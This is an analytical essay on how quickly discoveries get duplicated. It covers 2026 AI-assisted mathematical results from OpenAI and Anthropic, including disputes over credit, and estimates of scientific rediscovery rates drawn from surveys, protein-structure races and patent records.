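DeepSeek's R1 had caught up with o1 on an exam written for high-school students. By the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic were settling research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Several times, two groups announced results on the same problem within days or hours of each other.

Proofs make it easier than usual to tell whether two groups have found the same thing, because other people can check both. A computer can check a proof written in the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, which tests every step against a fixed set of logical rules.

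| Problem | First announcement in 2026 | Next announcement | Reported cost | Route of the second group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős unit distances | OpenAI, May | Anthropic, days later | – | Prompted |
| Ten open problems | OpenAI, 1 August | Anthropic mathematician, five of the ten after 24 hours' work | $2,000 (OpenAI) | Prompted |
| Unclonable encryption | Ananth and Sahai | Ragavan, 3 hours 18 minutes later | – | Shared source |
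| Navier–Stokes equations | OpenAI, 8 September | Buckmaster and Alpöge, 20 November, a different version | Millions of dollars (OpenAI) | Disputed |
| Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, 20 November | Masullo's unfinished draft, hours later | – | No second proof yet |

### The Erdős unit-distance problem

In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points allow five such pairs, because they can form two equilateral triangles with a common side. Erdős knew that the number of pairs in a suitable grid grows slightly faster than *n*. He conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed *c* above zero, the number of pairs stays below *n*^(1+*c*) once *n* is large enough. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this by showing that for some fixed *c* above zero, there are arbitrarily large arrangements with more than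 *n*^(1+*c*) pairs.

Anthropic employees soon reported that their model Claude Mythos could solve the problem too. According to Developments Today's *Another claimed AI math breakthrough arrives fast*, they gave the problem to isolated copies of Mythos, which explored possible solutions and passed summaries to other copies. Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model, but it also found OpenAI's solution. The mathematician Daniel Litt called Anthropic's result "a bit worse".

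The people at Anthropic knew that the problem had been solved, so this was a prompted rediscovery, but Mythos may not have had that information. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, later described his usual method for such tests as fully autonomous, with a generic prompt and no internet access. A few days is also too short to train a large model on the news. Unlike a human mathematician who has heard that a conjecture is false, a model that finished training before the announcement can attempt the problem without that information. The main remaining hint is the choice of problem, which can be valuable.

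### OpenAI's ten results

An internal version of Astra, OpenAI's next major model, solved ten problems, and OpenAI published the solutions on 1 August. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, Willison (2026) quotes the company as saying that the main result on each problem had seen no progress for at least a decade. OpenAI also released Lean versions of the proofs.

Ehrhart's volume conjecture concerns how large a convex shape can be if its centre of mass is the only point in its interior with whole-number coordinates. In two dimensions, the largest possible area is 4.5, the area of the triangle with corners (−1, −1), (2, −1) and (−1, 2). Astra found the maximum volume for every dimension. Its other results included a disproof of Connes's rigidity conjecture, about when an algebra built from a group determines the group, and tighter limits on how densely spheres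 can fill high-dimensional space.

According to the announcement quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, finding the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 in total for tokens at the prices of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model at the time. Willison read the figure as the cost per problem, which would make the total up to $20,000. Either sum is small, but it covers only the successful attempts. Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company had tried other major problems and failed.

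Alpöge then gave the same ten problems to Claude Fable, another Anthropic model. He reported, in posts that Mowshowitz reproduces, that after 24 hours he had solutions to five: Connes's conjecture, Ehrhart's conjecture, and problems on arithmetic circuits, quantum games and lattices. He had cut off the model's internet access and taken further precautions against leaks. The two models had found basically the same argument only for Ehrhart's conjecture.

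Other people used ordinary chat to get both Fable and Sol to prove that non-sofic groups exist, which is one of the remaining five results. Those attempts are weaker evidence because nobody described similar precautions.

Fable faced an easier task than Astra, because OpenAI had already picked out ten problems that an AI model could solve. Suppose a laboratory tries 100 problems and solves ten, and a rival then solves five of those ten. The rival appears to succeed half the time, but if it had started with the original 100, it might have solved only those five, or 5%. This selection effect weakens some critics' conclusion that Astra was no great advance. The critics also complained that OpenAI had not tried its older model on the same problems as a control, which would have been useful.

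A published list of solved problems therefore helps competitors even if they never read the solutions, because they can use it to decide where to direct their computing time.

### Two papers from one model

Anyone who obtains an ordinary encrypted file can copy it, and both copies become readable if the key leaks. But nobody can perfectly copy an unknown quantum state, so cryptographers have tried to encrypt messages in quantum states that an attacker can't split into two usable versions. Earlier schemes for this "unclonable encryption" either were inefficient or relied on extra assumptions. Two papers have shown that an efficient scheme exists without those assumptions.

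Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reconstructs how the papers came to appear on the same day. Prabhanjan Ananth of the University of California, Santa Barbara, and Amit Sahai of the University of California, Los Angeles, submitted theirs at 10:35 a.m. Pacific time. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, submitted his 3 hours and 18 minutes later. A friend of Ragavan's, who was also Ananth's student, noticed the overlap before either paper was public.

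Ragavan and Sahai had heard the same question in a talk at the Simons Institute in Berkeley earlier that month. Both teams gave it to GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, which OpenAI had just released. Ragavan let the model work for two hours at a time and redirected it when necessary. Ananth and Sahai used software from Sahai's university that helps a model propose and criticise solutions. Both papers credit the model with the core ideas.

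Neither team copied the other, but this is a very clear case of shared-source discovery. Both teams had the same question and the same model, and they supplied mainly guidance and checking. Their workflows were quite different, which suggests that the model could find the proof fairly easily and that the result depended little on who was using it. Ragavan had tried the problem without success a couple of years earlier, and this time he solved it in two weeks and a day.

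They also had access to the same literature. Just before posting, Ananth realised he had seen the model's first construction somewhere. Anne Broadbent of the University of Ottawa and her colleagues had published essentially the same scheme earlier that year. The new contribution was the proof that it was secure enough. Broadbent said that with so many schemes and conjectures in print, it felt as if researchers had handed the result over "on a silver platter".

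This case provides little evidence about competition between laboratories, since both teams used an OpenAI product. It does show that an insight lead is hard to keep when the insight comes from a commercial model, because every other customer can get it too. Ananth had expected something like this.

### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as water and air move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite somewhere after a finite time. This is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million. The Euler equations describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction, and many mathematicians saw a blowup in these equations as a step towards solving the prize problem.

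Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed and published a promising approach, which Tao (2026), a leading mathematician, summarised roughly as follows.

1. Start with a flow and add a small ripple that varies much more rapidly and occupies a small region.
2. Let the existing flow amplify the ripple exponentially, while the ripple has hardly any effect on the flow.
3. Just before the blowup, the ripple takes over. It then plays the part of the existing flow for a new, even finer ripple.
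4. Repeat the process without end.

The construction also needs an outside force on the fluid, and in earlier versions this force was not smooth enough. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, with a lot of help from AI, made the construction work with a smooth force for the Euler equations and several others. They released the result on 7 September 2026. The next day OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations themselves.

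#### The dispute

OpenAI said it started work on 1 September, after its researchers heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium Prize Problems. It used about 10,000 agents and spent "millions of dollars" on computing, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the rumours were about Anthropic's models and that the company wondered whether its own could do as well.

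Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of his and Alpöge's progress that week and had then rushed to pursue the same approach. He also worried that OpenAI might have used his private work in Codex, its programming tool. He further alleged that Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher, had pressed him to drop Alpöge as an author because Alpöge worked for a competitor.

OpenAI denied using the pair's work. Bubeck told reporters that nobody had given the model their prompts or proofs, and that it had solved the Euler problem by totally different means. But Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that he said the model's Navier–Stokes proof used a method similar to theirs. Altman, however, wrote that the approaches appeared to be different. The company said it had not looked at either man's user data while working on the proof. It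 said it could not rule out that "de-identified data" from their use of its products had helped improve its models, but thought this unlikely.

The similar method is weak evidence of copying, because Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had already published its basis. A solution also seemed near, since Tao (2026) wrote on 3 September that a mainly AI-generated one was becoming increasingly realistic. Another group used a neural network to find a candidate flow and released evidence for an Euler blowup at almost the same time as Buckmaster and Alpöge, though it had not yet proved that the candidate was stable. Tao (2026) called that work "completely independent" and the timing a coincidence.

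The dates do not clear OpenAI, however, because Bubeck said the model developed the proof over the weekend of 5 and 6 September, after Buckmaster says the news had reached the company. Even on OpenAI's own account, the work was at least loosely prompted, because the company spent millions of dollars on problems of this kind in response to rumours. It is unclear whether OpenAI also learned which method was working, a partial leak that would have been far more useful than a rumour.

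The rumours also seem to have been wrong, or at least premature. Buckmaster and Alpöge's September paper concerned the Euler equations, which are not on the prize list, and Alpöge's timeline for the Riemann hypothesis begins in October. A false report that a problem has been solved can evidently prompt a successful search if the searcher believes it.

OpenAI published both a written proof and a Lean proof. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the two do not correspond. The Lean proof can still establish the theorem, but the mismatch makes OpenAI's method harder to compare with Buckmaster and Alpöge's, because whether they are similar may depend on which proof is used.

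Scientific American reported that Buckmaster soon called the extent of what the models could now do "a far bigger story" than his complaint.

#### The November result

On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge announced their own Navier–Stokes blowup, again with heavy use of AI. Theirs needs no outside force, so the fluid reaches infinite speed through its own motion. The prize rules allow a smooth force, but a blowup without one is closer to what most people take the question to mean.

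*Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 2026) listed it alongside a similar result for the Euler equations by the same two men and Matei Coiculescu. The Euler proof was readable and checked in Lean, while the Navier–Stokes write-up was still incomplete. The second result is stronger than OpenAI's, and its authors had seen OpenAI's proof, so the 11 weeks between OpenAI's weekend in September and this announcement are not a rediscovery lag.

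### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. There are 455,052,511 primes below ten billion, and a standard formula overestimates the number by 3,104. If the hypothesis is true, the error for a large number *x* never exceeds √*x* × ln *x* / 8π, which is about 92,000 here. Riemann stated it as a claim about the zeta function, which encodes the primes. He conjectured that, apart from some trivial cases, all the points where the function equals zero lie on a single line.

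Alpöge announced on 20 November that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof also covers a family of related functions called Dirichlet *L*-functions, and so establishes one form of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. In his note, Alpöge describes the argument as a descendant of one by Sergei Stepanov, who settled a simpler analogue of the problem. Stepanov bounded the number of solutions of an equation by building a polynomial that vanishes several times over at each of them. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 zeros, so if it vanishes five times at every solution, there are at most 20 solutions. Vanishing several times over has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers, so Claude suggested imitating it with a very long chain of steps called theta lifts.

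Alpöge published 17 million lines of Lean code without a readable proof. Volunteers soon compiled the code and ran it through several independently written checkers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that on 21 November the communities that maintain Lean and its mathematical library said they had "full confidence" in the code. Four days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed every check, according to *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026).

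The timeline in Alpöge's note runs for 41 days, from 6 October to 16 November. Häggström (2026) recalls in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?* that OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical results on 6 October, including one on a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge credits OpenAI with choosing a problem in which he immediately recognised Stepanov's argument without the repeated zeros. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, takes OpenAI's result to be the first entry in the timeline. The six weeks therefore probably began with a rival's publication. If OpenAI had kept its October results private, Anthropic's proof might have come later.

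#### Masullo's draft

A few hours after Alpöge's announcement, the Stanford mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, who had worked on it for about twelve years without AI. The draft aims to prove the hypothesis for a wider range of functions than Alpöge's proof covers. Vakil (2026) wrote in *Hurried Announcement* that Masullo's former supervisor, Brian Conrad, had been studying the work for months. They had hoped to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish it before telling anyone, but now it seemed best to release the draft as it was.

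Masullo used a different approach from Alpöge and Claude, so his work is highly independent of the AI proof. According to 凤凰网's *黎曼猜想一夜被“证明”两次，人类和AI都没赢* (2026), he started from a formula by Alain Connes that links primes to zeros but works only for finitely many primes at a time, and tried to extend it to all primes.

The draft is not yet a proof. About eight hours after it appeared, Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. By 25 November, 凤凰网's *历时12年的纯人工黎曼猜想证明草稿《素数的音乐》仓促公开，AI浪潮下将迎来什么结局？* (2026) reported that readers doubted a key calculation and had found a step that did not follow. The part meant to derive the final conclusion contained only placeholder text. Masullo said the mathematics was finished, but he knew the paper contained many errors and was unfit to submit or circulate. Conrad said a major revision was under way.

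Some of the errors may be easy to fix. Persiflage (2026), a number theorist who blogs under that pen name, warns in *Initial Thoughts on RH* that AI models often raise serious-sounding objections to small mistakes. But Persiflage also heard rumours around 2017 that Masullo had proved the Riemann hypothesis and several other great conjectures, and doubted them at the time. For now the Riemann hypothesis is a singleton, with one proof and one unfinished attempt.

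### How announcements bunch together

The two projects were at least a year apart, but their release dates were close, and newspapers presented 20 November as a near tie in a race. If Alpöge had announced nothing, Masullo's draft would probably have stayed private until late 2027.

Suppose group A finishes in January and group B is on course to finish in December. If B hears nothing, the recorded gap will be eleven months. If A's announcement leads B to post a draft the next day, the gap will be one day. If B gives up, no second discovery will be recorded. Merton worried about this last case, which hides multiples. Rushing to publish instead makes slow followers look fast and can make an unfinished attempt look like a multiple.

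The same thing happened in September, when Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler result and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result appeared a day apart because each side knew about the other. Tao wrote that Buckmaster and Alpöge "had to release far earlier than planned due to external events".

Companies also have their own reasons for choosing when to announce a result. Alpöge had his proof late on Sunday 15 November and asked Anthropic's chief executive whether he could announce it. He writes that there was "a constraint to respect" but does not say what it was. The announcement came that Friday, one day after the company's shares began trading, and he rejects the cynical explanation for the timing. The delay was as long as some of the gaps that journalists were measuring.

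A better measure would compare the dates on which each group first had a complete result and take into account what each had heard by then. Usually only the groups know these details. The submission times of the unclonable-encryption papers are more trustworthy, because neither team knew of the other before both had submitted.

### Matching outputs and secret methods

A laboratory's valuable secrets concern how to build a model that can prove theorems: which data to use, how to reward good reasoning and how to make thousands of agents cooperate. Fable solved five of Astra's ten problems, which showed that Anthropic's model had much of the same mathematical ability but not whether Anthropic had found the same training methods as OpenAI.

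These episodes are evidence about capability leads but poor evidence about insight leads. OpenAI's lead over Anthropic on those five problems was small in August, and possibly zero, since Fable already existed when OpenAI made its announcement. With o1, outsiders could eventually compare methods because DeepSeek and Moonshot published theirs. OpenAI and Anthropic have published proofs and some of the prompts and working arrangements behind them, but outsiders can learn very little about training from proofs.

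The amount of human help also varied greatly. OpenAI obtained most of its October results with a single prompt each, whereas Alpöge guided Claude towards the Riemann proof through repeated expert work, according to a Quanta Magazine article that Torres summarises. Persiflage could not tell how much of Alpöge's success came from skill with AI and how much from better models and more computing power. A laboratory with an equally good model but without Alpöge's help might have taken much longer.

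### Do models trained on the same literature count as independent?

Mathematicians who read the same journals can still make discoveries independently. Physicists in four countries, for example, started from the same published work and separately derived the four-factor formula. But a physicist in 1940 had read only a small part of the literature, while large language models are trained on much of what mathematicians have put online. Two such models therefore probably have more in common than two people do.

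When rival laboratories' models are similar, a given problem is less likely to be solved, but any lead from solving it is likely to be shorter because a rival is more likely to be able to match the solution at once. Suppose two models each have a 10% chance of solving a problem this month. If their successes are unrelated, the chance that at least one solves it is 19%, and if the first does, the second still has only a 10% chance. If the models have exactly the same strengths and weaknesses, the chance that either solves it falls to 10%, but whenever one does, the other does too.

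The 2026 results fall somewhere in between. Fable reached four of its five results by different arguments from Astra's, and Mythos often reached the unit-distance result in its own way. The models are clearly not copies of one another, but they drew on the same human work. Astra's theorem on quantum games continues from a 2016 paper by Henry Yuen, and OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof follows work by Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa.

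The laboratories also learned from each other. Alpöge recalls realising that Navier–Stokes would be solved while he was exploring Ehrhart's conjecture, a problem he credits OpenAI with choosing. If so, OpenAI's August paper encouraged the work on Navier–Stokes, and Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of exploiting that work's progress in September.

It seems fair to count models from different laboratories as separate discoverers if neither had access to the other's answer. Their discoveries are still weaker evidence that a result was inevitable than discoveries by two groups of people with different educations would be. Two runs of one model, as with unclonable encryption, should count as little more than one discovery. OpenAI's admission about de-identified data makes independence harder to establish, because a model may learn from unpublished work that customers typed into it, and nobody may be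 able to trace the influence afterwards.

If OpenAI and Anthropic published every problem they had attempted, including their failures, researchers could measure how often their models succeed and fail on the same ones. OpenAI has said only that it tried some major problems and did not solve them.

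## How often discoveries are duplicated, and what wait that implies

Public-key cryptography, the hydrogen bomb and flow matching are well known partly because more than one group came up with them. Such cases show that rediscovery can be quick, but they can't be used to estimate how common it is. That requires taking all the discoveries in a field and counting how many were also made by someone else. Clancy gathered several such counts, and in most of them only a few percent of discoveries, or far fewer, had a second discoverer.

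### Counting from all discoveries

In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Clancy reports that 63% had been scooped, meaning they had lost a result to a rival, at least once in their careers. The share who had already been scooped on their current project, 1.2%, is more useful for estimating a rate. If the average respondent was halfway through a project, the chance of being scooped over a whole project is about 2.5%. That is probably a little low, because some researchers drop a project as soon as a rival publishes and would no longer have called it current.

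A better count comes from structural biology, where researchers work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require them to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank before publication, and the database keeps it secret until release, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, used this delay to find teams that had solved the same problem without seeing each other's answer.

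1. Group together proteins whose amino-acid sequences are at least 50% alike.
2. Find the first structure released in each group.
3. Look for another team that uploaded its own structure before that release but released it later.

One such race involved a protein complex that includes the enzyme P450cam. A team at Leiden University collected its data in February 2012, seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. But the Irvine team uploaded its structure in March 2013, a week before the Leiden team, and released it two months before them. The Leiden team said the two proteins had essentially the same position and orientation in both structures.

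Hill and Stein found 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or just under 5%. A project's chance of losing such a race was 2.9%. These figures leave out the closest finishes, because Hill and Stein excluded teams that released within two weeks of each other.

*Quantifying simultaneous innovations in evolutionary medicine* (Painter, van der Wouden and colleagues, 2020) tracked new technical terms in 6,456 papers by people interested in that field. It used software to pick out words far more frequent in a paper than in ordinary American English, then looked for those that first appeared between 2007 and 2011. According to Clancy, 3,488 of the new terms appeared again in a later year, and 197 of these (5.6%) had appeared in more than one paper in their first year. Clancy thinks 2% to 3% is more realistic, since one author may have written several of the papers.

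Painter and colleagues looked more closely at only the terms that appeared in every later year. Five of these had first appeared in several papers at once: "metabolites", "chromatin", "triglyceride", "epigenome" and "exome". Judging by their authors and citations, the 22 papers contained 19 independent introductions. But biologists elsewhere already used all five words, and the papers had little else in common. One of those that introduced "triglyceride" was about the lungs of rats and another was about metabolic disease in Samoans. The study shows that several papers can independently bring the same word into a field at once, which is very different from two groups making the same discovery.

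Michaël Bikard identified simultaneous discoveries by looking for pairs of papers that other scientists repeatedly cite side by side in the same brackets. Scientists who do this probably think both papers deserve credit for one result. His automated search of the biomedical literature found 10,927 such pairs. In INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*, he explains that users can set their own threshold for a true pair, based on joint citations, similarity of wording, months between publication, and whether a journal printed the papers back to back.

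PubMed, the index Bikard used, lists 29.3 million papers, so the pairs amount to about 0.04% of the total. The real rate must be higher, because the method finds a pair only if each paper has at least five citations and the full text is available for at least three papers that cite both. If one paper in a hundred qualifies, the 10,927 pairs amount to 3.7% of the 293,000 qualifying papers, although Clancy argues that the rate would still be well below 3%.

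Patent records give the lowest figure for duplication. Until 2013, US law awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else applied first. When two applicants claimed much the same invention, the patent office could open a proceeding called an interference to decide between them. The office issued 1,329 interference decisions from 1998 to 2014, compared with about 6.3 million successful applications in the corresponding years.

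| Count | What it covers | Duplicates | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagstrom | Current projects of 1,947 academics | – | 1.2% so far, about 2.5% per project |
| Hill and Stein | 67,297 protein projects | 3,279 in a race | 4.9% in a race, 2.9% scooped |
| Painter and colleagues | 3,488 new terms | 197 | 5.6% |
| Bikard | 29.3 million biomedical papers | 10,927 pairs | 0.04% |
| Patent interferences | 6.3 million patent applications | 1,329 decisions | 0.02% |

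Another patent measure gives a much higher rate of duplication than interferences do. Within ten years, examiners had cited about 14% of a large sample of US patents as grounds for rejecting someone else's later application as not new. Many of those applicants could narrow their claims and still get a patent. Clancy estimates that at most 57% of these rejections prevented a patent, so at most about 8% of the sampled patents were fully reinvented within a decade. He puts little weight on this number because some of the later applicants may have known about the earlier patent and tried to work around it.

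### Estimating singletons from a list of multiples

A list of multiples contains no singletons, but it can still yield an estimate of them if one assumes a pattern for how many people make each discovery. The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested the Poisson distribution, which describes how often something happens when it has many independent chances to happen and each chance is small. If *μ* is the average number of people who make a given discovery, the share of discoveries made by exactly *k* people is

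*μ*^*k* × *e*^(−*μ*) / *k*!

Simonton says in *Abstracts 1-199* that this formula accounts for almost all the variation in Merton's list and in the 1922 list by Ogburn and Thomas. Of Merton's 264 multiples, 179 had two discoverers, 51 had three, 17 had four, 6 had five and 11 had more, for an average of 2.58 discoverers each. A Poisson distribution with *μ* of about 1.4 has the same average among its multiples.

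| Number of discoverers | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of possible discoveries | 24.7% | 34.5% | 24.2% | 11.3% | 3.9% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Expected among 264 multiples | – | – | 156 | 73 | 26 | 7 | 2 |
| Merton's list | – | – | 179 | 51 | 17 | 6 | 11 |

On these numbers, a quarter of possible discoveries are never made. Of those that are made, 46% (34.5 out of every 75.3) are singletons. Simonton concluded that missed discoveries are too common for scientific progress to be inevitable, and that luck plays a large part. In a later study of 579 multiples, he again found most support for chance, followed by the state of knowledge at the time.

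The estimate of 46% is fragile because it extends a curve to values for which the list has no data. Li and colleagues examined four collections of multiples, including Merton's and Simonton's list of 1,434. All four contain more discoveries with a large number of discoverers than the Poisson formula predicts. The last column of the table shows this for Merton's list, which has 11 such cases where the formula predicts two.

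Li and colleagues instead fitted a power law, in which the number of discoveries falls as a fixed power of the number of discoverers. In Merton's list, the drop from 179 discoveries with two discoverers to 51 with three corresponds to a power of about 3.1. Extending that curve back to one discoverer gives roughly 1,500 singletons, or 85% of all discoveries. Singletons could therefore be slightly under half of discoveries or the great majority, depending on the curve fitted to the list, and the direct counts favour the higher estimate.

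### Errors in both directions

Historical lists exaggerate duplication when they put different things under one name, an objection the economist Jacob Schmookler made in 1966. Two people who each built "a steamboat" may have solved different problems, and one boat might not have been a substitute for the other. For measuring how long a lead lasts, a second discovery counts only if it would have given its owner what the first one gave.

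Newer methods can have the same fault. Li and colleagues treat influential papers as multiples if later authors cite them in place of the same earlier paper. By this test, James Watson and Francis Crick's paper on the structure of DNA and Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling's are multiples, because both replaced Linus Pauling and Robert Corey's paper, which proposed a mistaken model. But Watson and Crick had seen Franklin and Gosling's data, so the two papers are poor evidence of independent discovery.

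Citation methods can also miss real duplicates. *Is Science Inevitable?* relies on the disruption index, which scores a paper highly if later authors cite it without citing its references. If one of two simultaneous discoverers cites the other, later authors will often cite both. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* points out that the citing paper then gets a low score, as if it merely extended the other. This must happen often, since a third of the scooped papers in Hill and Stein's study cite the paper that beat them.

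Counts of published duplicates are too low, because publication stops or diverts people who are still working on the same problem. The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner tested theories of multiples in 1983 with this effect of communication in mind. Hill and Stein observed it in teams that had collected their X-ray data but not yet solved the structure when a rival released one. Those that carried on took 1.4 years longer to publish than teams that had already uploaded their structures. They tended to add more proteins, wrote more about what the protein does than about its shape, and more often used an existing structure, such as the winner's, as a template. Their papers look like follow-up work, although they began as independent attempts.

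Most teams that had already finished still published after losing the race, which reduced their chance of publication by only 2.6%. The protein count therefore misses few completed duplicates, but it can't include the much larger group of researchers who would have started on the problem a few years later.

Scientists overestimate their risk of being scooped. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project, and to estimate the chance that someone would scoop them before publication. The average answer was 27%, while the actual figure in the most comparable part of the database was 8.1%. Some respondents may have had in mind rivals whose work only partly overlapped with theirs. Even so, the result weakens one of Merton's arguments, that the rush to publish shows how close the competition is, because researchers hurry in response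 to the risk they perceive, which seems to be about three times the actual risk.

### Promising targets draw more rivals

Discoveries vary widely around the averages. The 8.1% figure is for races in which at least one team published in *Science*, *Nature* or *Cell*, whereas the figure for all projects was 2.9%. Structures with more than one discoverer averaged 26 citations in five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

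Citations accumulate after publication, so these figures alone can't show that researchers knew in advance which proteins mattered. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein therefore predicted each structure's importance from information available before work began, such as whether the protein occurs in humans and how many papers already discussed it. Structures predicted to be more important attracted more competitors, and teams finished them sooner and less carefully. In Clancy's summary of the data, the most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group.

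Other fields show the same tendency less clearly. In Hagstrom's survey, scientists with more citations were more likely to have been beaten to a discovery, even after accounting for how much they had published. Patents that proved valuable also led examiners to reject more later applications. Neither finding distinguishes ideas that looked important beforehand from those that became important later.

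### Communities cut off from each other

If publication hides slow rediscoveries, one way around the problem is to study researchers who could not read each other's work. The First World War split European and American science into two camps. Journals from the other side arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations to enemy papers fell by 85%. In a study Clancy describes, Alessandro Iaria, Carlo Schwarz and Fabian Waldinger compared the titles of papers from the two sides. Before 1914, an American paper resembled papers from Germany and its allies about as closely as it resembled other American ones. The resemblance to enemy papers declined every year during the war, and although it stopped declining afterward, it did not fully recover.

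Soviet and American mathematicians spent much longer apart. Andrei Kolmogorov built a school of probability theory in Moscow from the 1930s, and his student Vladimir Arnold opened up another field, but American mathematicians did far less in these areas than you would expect from how many of them there were. When contact resumed around 1990, the Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis took a problem he had been unable to solve for 20 years to a Soviet colleague. Nobody he had asked in America could help, but Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems.

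Both cases suggest that separated communities come to work on different questions. They do not show that either side would have failed to find the other's results if it had looked. Physicists in four countries, working in wartime secrecy, derived the same reactor formula because they all wanted a reactor. Clancy also notes that the arrival of Soviet ideas had no obvious large effect on the overall quality of American mathematics. Perhaps the Americans already had the most important results, either from news that had crossed the Iron Curtain or from their own work.

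### From a rate to a wait

Suppose the hazard of rediscovery is a constant *h* per year. The chance that nobody else has found the idea after *t* years is then *e*^(−*ht*). If a count gives a chance *p* of rediscovery within a window of *w* years, then *e*^(−*hw*) = 1 − *p*, which rearranges to

*h* = −ln(1 − *p*) / *w*

The median wait, by which time someone has found half of such ideas, is ln 2 / *h*, or about 0.69 / *h*. The average wait, 1 / *h*, is longer because a few ideas take a very long time to find.

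| Chance of rediscovery per year | *h* | Median wait | Average wait | Chance that nobody finds it in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.025 | 27 years | 39 years | 60% |
| 10% | 0.105 | 6.6 years | 9.5 years | 12% |
| 50% | 0.693 | 1 year | 1.4 years | About one in a million |

Clancy applied the same reasoning to the counts. If researchers face a 2% to 3% chance of losing the race on a one-year project, and that chance stays the same each year afterwards, 54% to 67% of ideas would still have no second discoverer after 20 years. If the project takes two years, the range is 74% to 82%. Clancy concluded that if someone erased a typical paper or patent from history, probably nobody would reproduce it within 20 years.

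The wait depends as much on the length of the window as on the percentage, and a one-year window is too long for proteins. Hill and Stein's 2.9% is the chance of losing the race between a structure's upload and its release, usually two to six months later. With a four-month window, *h* is 0.088 and the median wait is about eight years, compared with 24 for a one-year window. The median is about four years with a two-month window and twelve with a six-month window. Even an average protein structure therefore faces a yearly chance of duplication close to the 10% that Clancy suggests for important papers.

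The true wait for a protein may be even shorter. Many of the 67,297 projects were follow-ups on proteins whose shape was already known, so no team could lose priority on them. Dividing the 1,611 races by the 30,153 groups of similar proteins in the database gives a rate of about 5%, which would bring the median wait down to roughly four years. But structural biology is unusual, because everyone can see which proteins remain unsolved and most teams use the same technique. Fields with vaguer questions should have longer waits.

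### Which ideas have a backup

An average rate is misleading if some ideas are much more likely to be rediscovered than others. Suppose that out of 100 ideas, ten are obviously promising and have a 16% chance of rediscovery each year, while the other 90 have a 1% chance. The average is 2.5%, as in the first row of the table. After 20 years, other people will probably have found all ten of the promising ideas but only about 16 of the others. The median wait is four years for a promising idea and 69 years for an ordinary one, whereas the average rate implies 27 years for both.

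Clancy draws a similar distinction. When people can recognise an idea's importance in advance, many groups pursue it, so if one fails, another is likely to succeed. Ideas that look important only afterwards are most at risk, because few people are looking for them. If the one person who might have had such an idea gives up, others could take decades to find it.

The cases from cryptography fit this well. RSA appeared within a year of Diffie and Hellman's description of the problem, whereas outsiders had no such description to lead them to differential cryptanalysis and took about fourteen years to find it. A wait that long is not extraordinary, since even if ideas had a 10% chance of being rediscovered each year, 23% would go fourteen years without being rediscovered.

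An obviously important problem can still go unsolved for a long time if it is very hard. Mathematicians had known since the nineteenth century how much the Riemann hypothesis mattered, but nobody proved it until Alpöge and Claude did in November 2026. Many rivals raise the total hazard only if each has a reasonable chance of success. The evidence from proteins can't settle how far difficulty offsets popularity, because most of those structures can be solved with a known method and several months or years of work.

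### Why the chance does not stay constant

The chance of rediscovery rises when a new tool or finding makes an idea easier to reach. If an idea has a 1% chance of being rediscovered each year for ten years, and a new tool then raises that chance to 50%, the median wait is just under 11 years. Someone who measured the rate in the first decade and assumed it would last would have predicted 69 years. The chance of rediscovering the idea of a neutron chain reaction jumped in this way when physicists heard about fission.

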